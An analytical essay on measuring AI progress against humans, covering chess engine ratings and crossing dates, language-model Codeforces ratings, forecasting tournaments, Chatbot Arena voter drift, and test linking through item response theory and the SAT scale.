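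Old programs can also help test for drift in the human rating pool. Suppose a dedicated computer scored 50% against Swedish players who averaged 1900 in 1988. If it now scored 50% against players who averaged 1850, then players rated 1850 today would play about as well against it as players rated 1900 did in 1988. With 400 games in each period, the 50-point difference would have a standard error of about 25 points. However, today's players may have learned more about beating old computers, which would look the same as deflation.

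### How far the crossing date can move

According to AI Impacts, the best machine's rating passed the best human's in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on SSDF's list. The human record was 2851, set by Kasparov in 1999. Hippke used the same top-rated machines at each year's end but put the crossing in 2005, when Shredder 9.0 was rated 2808. The dates differ because the two compare machines with different human ratings. Kasparov retired from tournament chess in 2005, and the best active players in 2006 were rated only slightly above 2800.

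A line at 2800 would give an even earlier date. Karlsson, SSDF's chairman, reported in *The first chess program to break 2800* in 2003 that Shredder 7.04 was rated 2810. By the end of that year its rating had fallen to 2791, and a year later Shredder 8.0 reached exactly 2800. When the curve is this close to the line, a 19-point change within a few months can move the crossing date by a year.

An error in the link between SSDF's scale and FIDE's matters more. If machines gain $b$ points a year and the link is wrong by $\Delta$ points, the crossing date is wrong by

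$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta}{b}$$

years. At 50 points a year, an error of 100 points moves the date two years. But this formula assumes a straight line, and the year-end leaders did not rise evenly. Raising or lowering SSDF's whole list gives these dates for the first year-end leader above 2851:

| Change to SSDF's ratings | Crossing date | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Up 100 points | 2002 | Deep Fritz 7.0 |
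| Up 50 points | 2005 | Shredder 9.0 |
| No change | 2006 | Rybka 1.2 |
| Down 50 points | 2006 | Rybka 1.2 |
| Down 100 points | 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 |

Raising the list by 100 points moves the crossing date by four years, not two, because the leader gained only 49 points between 2002 and 2005. SSDF made a 100-point change in 2000. Without it, the same games and programs would have given a crossing date of 2002, the year Kramnik drew his match with Deep Fritz.

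A stretched rating scale can also delay the estimated date when programs matched Kasparov. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that SSDF's ratings were too high for the top programs and too low for the bottom ones. Suppose the list was right at 2400 and each 100 points above that was worth only 80 against people. A program would then need 2964 on the list to equal Kasparov's 2851, and none reached that before Deep Rybka 3 in 2008. If each 100 points were worth only 50, the date would be 2015.

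The machines' lead of about 166 points in the events of 2004 to 2006 makes such a late date implausible. Their opponents were mostly rated near 2700, so the machines' rating was roughly 2870, with a standard error of 65. This estimate doesn't depend on SSDF's list, and it supports a crossing in the middle of that decade, give or take two or three years.

Drift in human ratings has little effect on the crossing date because it matters only over the seven years between Kasparov's record and 2006. At 40 points a decade, the highest published estimate, it would amount to 28 points.

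### Forty-nine years without a large jump

Drift has more time to build up in AI Impacts' other main figure, the 49 years machines took to go from beginner to superhuman. Published estimates of drift run from about 5 to 40 points a decade, or 0.5 to 4 points a year. Machines gained 50 points a year, so drift changes the slope by 1% to 8%. Over 49 years it adds up to between 25 and 196 points, or six months to four years of machine progress. Machines gained less skill than the curve shows if human ratings inflated, and more if they deflated.

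The starting point is similarly uncertain. The curve rises 43 points a year from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006. If the Bernstein program was 200 points below Moravec's figure, machines reached beginner level about five years later, in 1962. If it was stronger, they still could not have reached that level much before 1957, because there were hardly any earlier programs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* mentions one that Alan Turing published in 1951, which a person had to carry out on paper.

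The shortest reasonable period is therefore 40 years, from 1962 to 2002, and the longest is 57 years, from 1951 to 2008. Chess machines took several decades to cross the human range on any of these assumptions. The second digit of the 49-year estimate is not meaningful, so a game in which machines took 45 or 55 years would not really differ from chess.

AI Impacts also looked for discontinuities, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. It assumed a straight-line trend in the year-end ratings and found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, but found one of about four years in 2008.

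From 1984 to 2007 the leading program's rating rose by about 57 points a year, so the trend predicted 2992 for 2008. Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3238, which put it 246 points, or 4.3 years, ahead of the trend. Subtracting the 120 points that the average program gained from new computers leaves a lead of 126 points, or 2.2 years. The top rating then hardly changed for four years, and at the end of 2012 it was 3221, close to the 3219 or so that the old trend predicted.

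A jump equal to ten years of progress would be about 570 points, and no known error in SSDF's list is large enough to hide one. But joining sources carelessly can create an apparent jump almost that large. If Deep Blue is plotted at 2900 in a series that otherwise contains home computers, it stands about 500 points above the trend from 1984 to 1996, which is almost nine years of progress in one year. Plotted on a separate line with the earlier large machines, Deep Blue falls close to the long-term trend.

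### Deep Blue in 1997 and Rybka in 2006

The nine-year gap between Deep Blue's win and Rybka's 2902 rating is mostly due to the difference in computers. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with special chess chips, while Rybka got its rating running on an ordinary 1200 MHz Athlon. In 1997 the best program on SSDF's list, HIARCS 6.0, was rated 2418. At 50 to 55 points a year, programs on home computers would have needed about nine years to gain the 482 points to reach 2900.

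The rest of the explanation is that the lower-rated player sometimes wins a match. If Deep Blue's true strength had been 100 points below Kasparov's, its expected score per game would have been 36%. Assuming half their games were draws, it would still have won a six-game match about 9% of the time. A rating averages results from many games against many opponents, and Deep Blue played too few games to have one.

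Short matches at faster time limits gave even earlier "crossings". In the same forum discussion about Chess Tiger, Laight recalled that Kasparov lost a match of 25-minute games to the program Genius in London in 1994. The version of Genius that led the Swedish list in April 1995 was rated 2439, more than 300 points below Kasparov, and SSDF later subtracted another 100 points. A chart of progress at that time limit would need its own ratings for both people and machines.

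Judging by Hippke's experiment, Stockfish 8 would probably have played at Kasparov's level on a computer from about 1990, if somebody had known how to write it. The date when computers matched the best human player is therefore 1997 for the strongest machine, 2006 for the best home program, or around 1990 for what the hardware could have done. A chart needs to state which of these it plots, along with the time limit.

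### What a rating of 3,700 means

In December 1999 Laight asked whether Chess Tiger's 2696 could be right, since only 11 people then had higher ratings. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer, replied that monkeys who played chess only with one another could have ratings above 2800. The 1999 SSDF list was less isolated than Hyatt's monkeys because SSDF had at least some games between programs and people, but the ratings since 2006 are closer to his example.

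Suppose a list rates a program at 3700. Within the list, this rating is useful for predicting results. The program should score about 66% against the one rated 3586 under the same conditions. The formula also predicts that Carlsen, at his highest rating of 2882, would score 0.9% against it, or one draw in about 56 games. If the program were rated 3900, the prediction would be one draw in about 176 games. Telling the two ratings apart would take several hundred games at a normal tournament pace, and no leading player has agreed to play them.

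A shorter match could still give a lower limit. If the program won all of 100 games, and its opponent could realistically do no better than draw, its lead would be at least about 730 points with 95% confidence. This would rule out the estimate of 3200 for Leela from the odds games, but it would not be enough to choose between 3700 and 4500.

Ratings may also have a ceiling. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that nobody will pass about 4000 because chess is a draw with best play. Once two programs can always hold the draw, the formula gives them equal ratings even if one understands the game much better. This argument makes a ceiling likely but does not show where it is, and Friedel's 4000 is an estimate with no calculation behind it. In about 2010, one of his readers extrapolated the rising share of draws between programs and got 3800, but now thinks 3700 may be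 closer.

The flattening of the year-end series fits this. The leader gained 44 points in 2020 but only 13 over the next three years combined. However, a few years on one list, with little change in the leading programs, cannot show that programs are close to perfect. In the model that Regan and colleagues built from move quality, a player who made no errors would have a rating of 3571. Stockfish 12 had already passed that figure on SSDF's list in 2020, because the two scales agree less the further they get from the human games used to calibrate them.

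The ceiling also depends on how the games begin. Another reader of Friedel's article recalled a website that had programs play from all 960 starting positions of a chess variant with shuffled pieces, and White won more often from some than from others. If testers choose openings in which one side is already close to winning, strong programs draw less, and the rating gaps between them widen again. A program's 3700 rating would then depend partly on the choice of openings, even if it played every position the same way.

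## Rating current AI models against human competitors

Chess programs lost their link to the human rating scale when people stopped playing them on equal terms. Such a link is easier to keep in programming contests, because everyone gets the same problems and the results are public. A laboratory can give a new model the problems from an old contest and work out where it would have finished.

### Placing a model in old contest standings

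Codeforces is a website that hosts live programming contests and rates its contestants on a scale like Elo's. *Solvita* (2026), which presents a way to make language models better at such contests, explains how to estimate a model's rating from the official standings and the ratings $R_i$ that the $n$ human contestants had beforehand. The model takes a place in the standings according to the problems it solved and its penalties. If it finishes in place $m$, its rating for that contest is the value of $r$ that satisfies

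$$m - 1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(r-R_i)/400}}$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of people who finish ahead of a contestant rated $r$. *Solvita* adds that the result is not an official Codeforces rating, because official ratings depend on the site's updates and eligibility rules.

If 1,000 people rated 1500 enter a contest and ten of them finish ahead of the model, its rating is about 2298. It would be 2579 with two people ahead and 2700 with one, so one place near the top changes the rating by about 120 points. A model that wins the contest has no finite rating, just as a program that wins every game has none.

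A model's results against a thousand opponents in one contest are not independent, because misreading a single problem can drop it behind hundreds of people at once. The formula for the error of a link assumes independent games, so it would make the rating look far too precise. Ratings can also vary widely between contests. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on two Nvidia models, the larger model was rated above 2600 in one contest and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems despite eight attempts at each. The paper therefore averages 51 contests from January to July 2025. If single-contest ratings had a standard deviation of 400 points, that average would have a standard error of 56.

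The best-documented series is in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025). It uses twelve Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all open to the site's stronger division and later than the models' training data.

| Model | Estimated rating | Percentile of Codeforces contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
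| o1-ioi, with a strategy for choosing submissions | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

These figures date from February 2025, so they show how the method works and not how good current models are.

The 2724 rating depends on how OpenAI scored o3's speed and chose which solutions to submit. Codeforces rewards speed, and a model can work on every problem at the same time. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. Using o3's real times on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 solutions, and a learned scoring function helped pick up to ten to submit. OpenAI's per-problem results show that o3 solved 73 of 102 problems. For each of 11 of these, ten solutions picked at random would probably all have failed, and random picks would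 have solved only about two of the 11 in total.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) instead estimates a model's human-scale rating from problem difficulties, without using places or times. After a contest, Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty $d$, defined so that a contestant rated $d$ has a 50% chance of solving it. The model's rating is the one that best explains which problems it solved. Applied to OpenAI's 102 problems, without the prior that *LiveCodeBench Pro* uses, this method gives o3 a rating of about 2830, with a standard error of 70, so the difference from 2724 could be due to chance.

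o3's results on individual problems look less like a person's. It solved problems rated 3300 and 3400 but failed one rated 2000, which a contestant at its level should solve 99% of the time. It also failed problems rated 1900 and 2000 that came last in their contests. The last problem is normally the hardest, so those two ratings may be wrong. Treating both as 3500 would raise o3's estimated rating to about 2880.

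Groups also differ in which contests they use. *CodeElo* (2025) left out contests for the stronger division because most models of the time struggled with even their easiest problems. That was reasonable then, but a much stronger model would finish at or near the top of the remaining contests, where its rating would depend on a handful of people. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) still used contests from January to July 2025.

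| Source | Contests | Attempts per problem | Speed and failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12, December 2023 to August 2024 | 10 | Median score of people with as many failures |
| *CodeElo* | 54, May to November 2024, without the stronger division | 8 | No time penalty |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 51, January to July 2025 | 8 | 50 points off per expected penalty in regular rounds |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | 40, January to July 2025, both divisions | 8 | Deduction for expected penalties |

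Contest rules can affect an AI system's result against human competitors more than the model itself does. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the same system scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold.

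A series built from different sets of contests is also affected by any drift in the Codeforces pool. If the pool deflated by 50 points between 2024 and 2025, an unchanged model would get a rating 50 points lower in the newer contests. Running an old model on new contests can check for this drift. Running a new model on old contests is a less reliable check, because the model may have seen the problems in training.

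A separate weakness of percentiles is that they depend on which contestants are counted. o1-preview's rating of 1258 was in the 62nd percentile. If the number of active contestants grew by a quarter and all the newcomers had ratings below 1258, that rating would move to the 70th percentile. Percentiles also compress the top of the scale. The 450 rating points between GPT-4o and o1-preview cover 51 percentile points, while the 510 between o1-ioi and o3 cover fewer than two.

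### Forecasters and bots

Forecasting tournaments let people and machines answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasonal tournaments for bots and asks ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer about 100 of the same questions. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the Pros' lead is

$$L = 100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{Pros}}}{p_{\text{bots}}}$$

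where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to yes. An average lead of 20 means that the Pros typically gave 22% more probability to what actually happened. A lead of 0.26 means about 0.3% more.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series. The table's interval for summer 2026 is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Pros' lead per question | 95% interval |
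|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

The lead fell sharply between mid-2025 and spring 2026. There are no measurements in between, so it could have fallen steadily or all at once. The further drop in summer is far too small to distinguish from chance. The data are consistent with a tie or with a lead of several points for either side.

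Changes in the mix of question types explain little of the fall. Metaculus notes that the 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, while the 2025 seasons added numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros tend to lead by more. In the second quarter of 2025, they led by 14.8 points on yes-or-no questions, 23.2 on numeric ones and 32.9 on multiple choice. Spring 2026 had 63 yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions. Weighting the 2025 leads by those counts gives an overall lead of 18.7 instead of 20.0, so the mix accounts for only about one point of the fall. It accounts for more of the earlier rise from 8.9 to 20.0, since the lead on yes-or-no questions alone rose only to 14.8.

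Easier questions could also have narrowed the gap, because two teams that are both nearly certain of the right answer get almost the same score. Estimated roughly from the intervals, the standard deviation of the lead on a single question fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 in spring 2026, so the teams disagreed much less in spring. It rose to about 32 in summer, assuming around 100 questions, but the lead was still close to zero, so easy questions cannot be the main reason the gap narrowed.

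The teams also change. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, and developers may update their bots during a season. Picking the top bots suits a curve of the best available machines, but the choice of team has a large effect on the result. In summer the top ten bots trailed the Pros by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. The two sides also worked under different conditions. In spring the Pros had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts, whereas the bots answered during the last hour and a half and could use fresher news.

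Individual results still favour people. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring.

Metaculus also tracks language models with one fixed prompt, which removes the effect of developers' improvements. It sets GPT-4o's score at zero, but a frozen model is a poor permanent baseline because its knowledge goes out of date. Metaculus therefore counts only the forecasts each model makes within a year of its first. The human lines on the chart can also move, because they are running averages over all the questions that both people and bots have answered. As of May 2026, a straight line through the models' scores would reach the Pros' level around June 2027, although the best custom bots had already come close in the spring tournament. As in chess, the crossing date depends on which machines the curve includes.

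ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Raw scores are not comparable because the forecasters answered different questions. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a correction that estimates how hard each question was. The correction uses the market's own score for questions from prediction markets. For questions built from datasets, it fits one number per question and one per forecaster, much as Elo's tables used shared opponents to link masters who had not played each other.

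In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had likely caught up. The superforecasters' adjusted score has not changed since July 2024, yet their published index fell 4.7 points in four months because it is rescaled against an anchor that had risen by 36.9%. A plot of the published index would have shown human skill declining even though the superforecasters had made no new forecasts.

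The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the new human baseline would go out of date too. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection has force because a baseline from one round starts to age as soon as the AI systems move on to other questions. *Not So Fast* also objects to AI systems that follow prediction markets. Systems in ForecastBench's tournament category receive the current market forecast, so some of their accuracy on market questions comes from the human traders who set the price.

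### Language models at chess

Language models learn chess as a side effect of training on general text. Early in 2025 they were too weak to be rated on the human scale. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), they played Stockfish at several strength settings and lost every game, even at the lowest setting. *SPIN-Bench* could therefore rate them only against one another, which makes them an isolated pool.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) has models play an engine at low skill settings and gives each model a performance rating based on its results. It corrects the rating for the advantage of playing White and calculates a margin of error from the number and closeness of the games. A player that chooses legal moves at random was rated −122, and the weakest language model in the comparison, o3-mini at its low setting, was rated only slightly higher. Ratings can be negative because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

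The margin of error accounts for luck in the games but assumes that the opponents' ratings are right, and they are often badly wrong. Stockfish has skill levels from 0 to 20. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that the engine searches just as deeply at low levels and still finds the good moves, but is programmed to often play a worse one. The paper lists approximate ratings from Stockfish's developers, based on games between copies of the engine, of 1320 for level 0, 1468 for level 1 and 2204 for level 5. It cautions that these ratings depend on the hardware, version and time limit.

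*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which tests chess engines written by AI coding agents, shows how much an engine's rating depends on how it is calibrated. For its calibration, the paper used games between Stockfish and two small engines, Rustic and Asymptote, rated 1820 and 2150 on the CCRL engine list. On an Apple laptop, Stockfish at skill level 5 rated 1658, give or take 126 points, which is 546 points below its developers' figure for the same setting.

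Stockfish can also play at a chosen Elo rating, but the gaps between its settings turned out to be larger than the actual gaps in strength. Engines set to 2400 and 2600 were about 100 points apart, and those set to 1800 and 2200 were about 300 apart. A program measured against these settings therefore seems to improve faster than it does.

Suppose a language model scores 25 points in 100 games against Stockfish at level 5. That puts it 191 rating points below its opponent, with a standard error of 40 if there are no draws. The developers rate level 5 at 2204, which would put the model at 2013, roughly a strong club player. The laptop calibration would put it at 1467, and treating the 126 points as a standard error raises the total standard error to about 132.

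The 1467 figure is not yet a human rating, because the small engines' ratings come from games between engines. If the engine list matched human ratings at 2400 but every 100 points below that corresponded to only 80 against people, the model's human rating would be 1654. The same 100 games can therefore support ratings from 1467 to 2013, although the calculated margin of error would be at most 78 points either way. A hundred games between club players with FIDE ratings and the chosen Stockfish setting, run on the same computer, would reduce this uncertainty, but more of the same games would not.

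*ChessArena* (2025) shortens the chain of comparisons between models and people by using Maia-1100, an engine trained to imitate human players. Maia has a rating of about 1600 from online games against people, which *ChessArena* describes as roughly the human average. The 1100 in its name is the rating of the players whose games it learned from. Maia probably plays better than they do because it predicts their most likely move, which leaves out many of their individual blunders. Mistaking 1100 for Maia's own rating would place a model 500 points too low. Online ratings also differ from FIDE ratings, as the odds games with Leela showed.

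### Voters instead of opponents

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, gives them ratings similar to those in chess without rating any humans. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The gap between two models' ratings predicts how they will split the votes, but the ratings don't show how either model compares with an average person or an expert.

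*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena first used Elo's running update and later changed to a normalised Bradley–Terry fit, which uses all the votes together, so their order no longer matters. The overall level of the ratings is set by convention, as in any pool with no outside link. Models that stay on the site long enough to be compared with their successors link one year's ratings to the next. They do this better than the chess masters Elo relied on, because the skill of a model with fixed weights doesn't change over time.

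The model behind some names on the list does change, however. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that 23 of the 129 names that appeared between May 2023 and August 2024 could refer to a changing model. To see whether the judges had changed, they excluded these names and analysed 1,260,967 votes between fixed models.

Chen and colleagues found that voters became harsher over time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase remained when each voter was compared only with themselves, and newcomers cast harsher first votes the later they arrived. Controlling for the difficulty and language of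 the prompts hardly changed the result, and neither did excluding the days around changes to the website.

The share of "both are bad" votes on the site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so a chart of user satisfaction would have shown no progress. Yet by then the average model would have scored about 78% against the average model of 2023.

This mostly didn't affect the Arena's ratings, because they depend on which model voters prefer. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed at about 66.5%, with an uncertainty of 1.9 percentage points over seven months, so the gap between two fixed models changed by no more than about 15 rating points. The share was less stable in 2023, when it fell by up to 9.4 percentage points, or roughly 70 rating points, though there were few votes then and they covered a small set of early models.

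The drift in voters' harshness can be corrected. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues used pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted this estimate from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

To give the Arena a human reference point, people would have to write some of the anonymous answers. *SPIN-Bench* did something similar with simple games such as Tic Tac Toe, rating people alongside the models they played. Written answers would be harder to arrange, because people take much longer than models to write them and voters could often recognise the human answer by its length or style.

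### Human competitors who use AI

All these comparisons need a group of humans whose results reflect their own skill. Covert AI use is the most direct threat to this in online contests, where nobody watches the contestants work. In the example of 1,000 people rated 1500, the model finished behind ten of them and got a rating of 2298. If 20 of the 1,000 secretly submit solutions from the same model, about half of them will finish ahead of it by chance. That puts the model behind about 20 people and lowers its rating by 122 points, to 2176. Once the cheaters' own ratings catch up with their results, the formula accounts for them, but by then they have taken points from honest contestants, whose ratings understate their skill.

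Choosing contests carefully only partly solves the problem of rating current models against humans. Contestants had no AI help on questions from before language models could solve them, but a new model may have trained on the answers. New questions avoid that, but the people solving them may have had AI help. A supervised contest such as the informatics olympiad avoids both issues, but it has only a few questions a year and different contestants each time. An old model with fixed weights can also help detect rating drift, since its estimated rating should fall if human competitors get stronger without their ratings rising.

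Metaculus keeps the Pros' forecasts private so that bots cannot copy them, but the Pros can openly consult language models, and some do. In an experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The near-tie of 2026 is therefore between bots and people who may be using similar models, and unaided people might do worse. Go has the same problem, but supervision cannot solve it there. Professionals' moves improved after AlphaGo, and what they learned from the machines is now part of their own skill.

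Some comparisons fail because people refuse to work without AI. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, had experienced software developers do some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took longer with the tools (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR then repeated the study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

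METR (2026) concluded that the new data did not give a reliable estimate of the current effect. More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it could not reliably measure time for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

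Withholding tasks from the study biases the result even if every remaining measurement is accurate. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 40% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The true average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, the study measures a saving of about 13%. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the speed-up is too low, and it is redesigning the study. A larger study with the same design would have the same bias, because the people who depend most on the tools would still be missing from the unaided group.

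## Linking tests through shared tasks

Rating pools measure players against other players, who learn, age and retire. Schools and testing companies usually measure people against tasks instead. An exam question reads the same in 2020 as it did in 2000, so if more candidates get it right, they have probably improved. Two exams that share some questions can therefore be put on the same scale, even if nobody took both. The same idea lets AI researchers compare a model with people it will never play.

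### Questions as opponents

Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes item response theory as a family of models that relate a hidden trait, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. The two-parameter version gives the chance that a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its slope, which sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A person one unit above it has a 73% chance if the slope is 1 and an 88% chance if the slope is 2.

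This is the Elo formula with a question as the opponent. If every slope were ln(10)/400, or 0.00576, and both $\theta$ and $b$ were in Elo points, the two formulas would be identical. Codeforces problem difficulties work in much the same way.

The scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is in Elo. Its unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves every prediction unchanged. Test designers usually fix both by setting the candidates' mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Two exams taken by different candidates are then like the two island chess clubs, each with its own zero.

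Shared questions can link tests because of a property that the glossary of the statistics program Stata calls invariance. If the model fits exactly, estimates of a question's difficulty and slope are the same, apart from sampling error, whichever group answers it.

### Ten shared questions, two of them leaked

Suppose an exam board sets 50 questions in 2000 and 50 in 2020, and ten questions appear in both years. It analyses each year separately, placing that year's average candidate at 0. All the questions have a slope of 1.

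| Shared question | Difficulty, 2000 | Difficulty, 2020 | Drop | Difficulty, 2020, if 7 and 9 leak | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0.5 | −1.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 3.6 |
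| 8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.99 | 1.19 |

The shared questions look 0.5 units easier in 2020. Their wording hasn't changed, so the average candidate must be 0.5 units better, and adding 0.5 to every 2020 ability puts both years on the 2000 scale. If the board reports scores on a scale where the 2000 candidates average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, the 2020 candidates average 550.

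Suppose every candidate sees the answers to questions 7 and 9 before the 2020 exam. About 95% of candidates then get each one right, which corresponds to a difficulty of about −3. The average drop rises to 1.19 and the board announces an average of 619. Because of two questions out of 50, the reported gain is more than twice the true gain. The 40 questions that are new in 2020 can't correct the mistake, because nobody answered them in 2000.

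Leaks like this are easy to spot. Eight of the drops in difficulty lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other two, for questions 7 and 9, are about seven times as large. Without those two, the average drop is 0.51. But this check relies on most of the shared questions being sound. If teachers drilled candidates on all ten, every difficulty would fall by a similar amount, which would look the same as an improvement in ability. A rating pool has the reverse problem, because when everyone in it improves together, their ratings don't show it.

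### IQ norms

Publishers of IQ tests give the test to a representative sample and set that sample's average to 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Every couple of decades they repeat this with a new sample. The average is therefore about 100 whenever a test is new, even if people's performance has changed.

In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn collected studies in which the same people had taken an old and a newer IQ test, and found that they scored higher against the old norms. He concluded that the average American had gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year, now known as the Flynn effect. A person who was average in 1978 would have scored about 114 by 1932 standards. Flynn linked the tests through people instead of questions, which works because a person's ability hardly changes if they take both tests within a few weeks.

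Unchanged questions lead to the same conclusion. Dutch conscripts took the same pattern-puzzle test from the early 1950s to the early 1980s, and their scores rose by the equivalent of about 20 IQ points.

The gains were uneven, however. Flynn later estimated that American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on questions that ask how two things are alike, but only about 2 on arithmetic. A link through similarity questions would put the average child of 1947 at 76 on the 2002 scale, while a link through arithmetic would put the same child at 98. Invariance fails here because some questions became much easier relative to others, so the estimated improvement depends on which questions the tests share.

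### The SAT, 1941 to 1995

The SAT, an American college admission test, by contrast kept its scale fixed for half a century. Dorans (2002) recounts in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* that until 1939 the examiners reset the average to 500 and the standard deviation to 100 at every sitting, which was unfair to anyone who sat the test with a strong group. In 1940 they began linking sittings through common questions, and from 1941 they linked every verbal score to a reference group, the 10,654 people who sat the test that April.

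The candidates changed a great deal as the number of colleges in the organisation that runs the test grew from 44 in 1941 to 350 in 1961. Yet average scores fell most later, between about 1963 and 1980, from about 475 to 425 on the verbal part and from 500 to 470 in mathematics. If the examiners had kept resetting the average to 500, they would have hidden the fall. The linked scale showed the fall but not its cause, because shared questions can't separate a change in who takes the test from a change in how well similar students do.

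The drawback was that 500 was no longer the average score. Education Week (1994) reported that many students, parents and teachers took any score below 500 as below average. Also, few forms of the verbal test were still hard enough for a perfect paper to earn 800, but the examiners awarded 800 anyway, so omitting one question out of 85 could lower a score by 30 or 40 points.

In April 1995 they moved the average back to 500, using 1,052,000 students from the class of 1990 as the new reference group. The conversion was nearly a constant shift for verbal scores but not for mathematics:

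| Share of the 1990 group at or above the score | Verbal, old | Verbal, new | Mathematics, old | Mathematics, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 620 | 680 | 690 | 680 |
| 10% | 570 | 640 | 650 | 640 |
| 25% | 500 | 570 | 560 | 570 |
| 50% | 420 | 500 | 470 | 500 |
| 75% | 340 | 420 | 380 | 430 |
| 90% | 280 | 360 | 310 | 360 |

The change kept everyone's rank the same but altered the distances between their scores. The average gap between male and female students in mathematics shrank from 43 points to 38, though no student's answers changed. Like FIDE's 2024 correction, the change makes scores from before and after it incomparable unless one set is converted to the other's scale.

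The statistician Samuel Wilks had advised against such a move in 1961. According to Dorans, Wilks reasoned that any reference group eventually loses its meaning, so it is better to freeze the scale and publish how current groups score on it. This advice suits charts of AI progress well, since the curve can stay where it is while each human line is labeled with a date.

Keeping a scale fixed takes regular checks, because small linking errors accumulate. Modu and Stern (1975), in *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*, looked for drift between 1963 and 1973. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, compared a 2005 form with a 2010 form by giving both in 2010. The 2005 form's new score conversion differed little from its original one, and they concluded that the reading and mathematics scales had drifted upward at most moderately.

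### Capability indices

Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that models typically reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. A long-term curve of AI skill therefore has to join many benchmarks.

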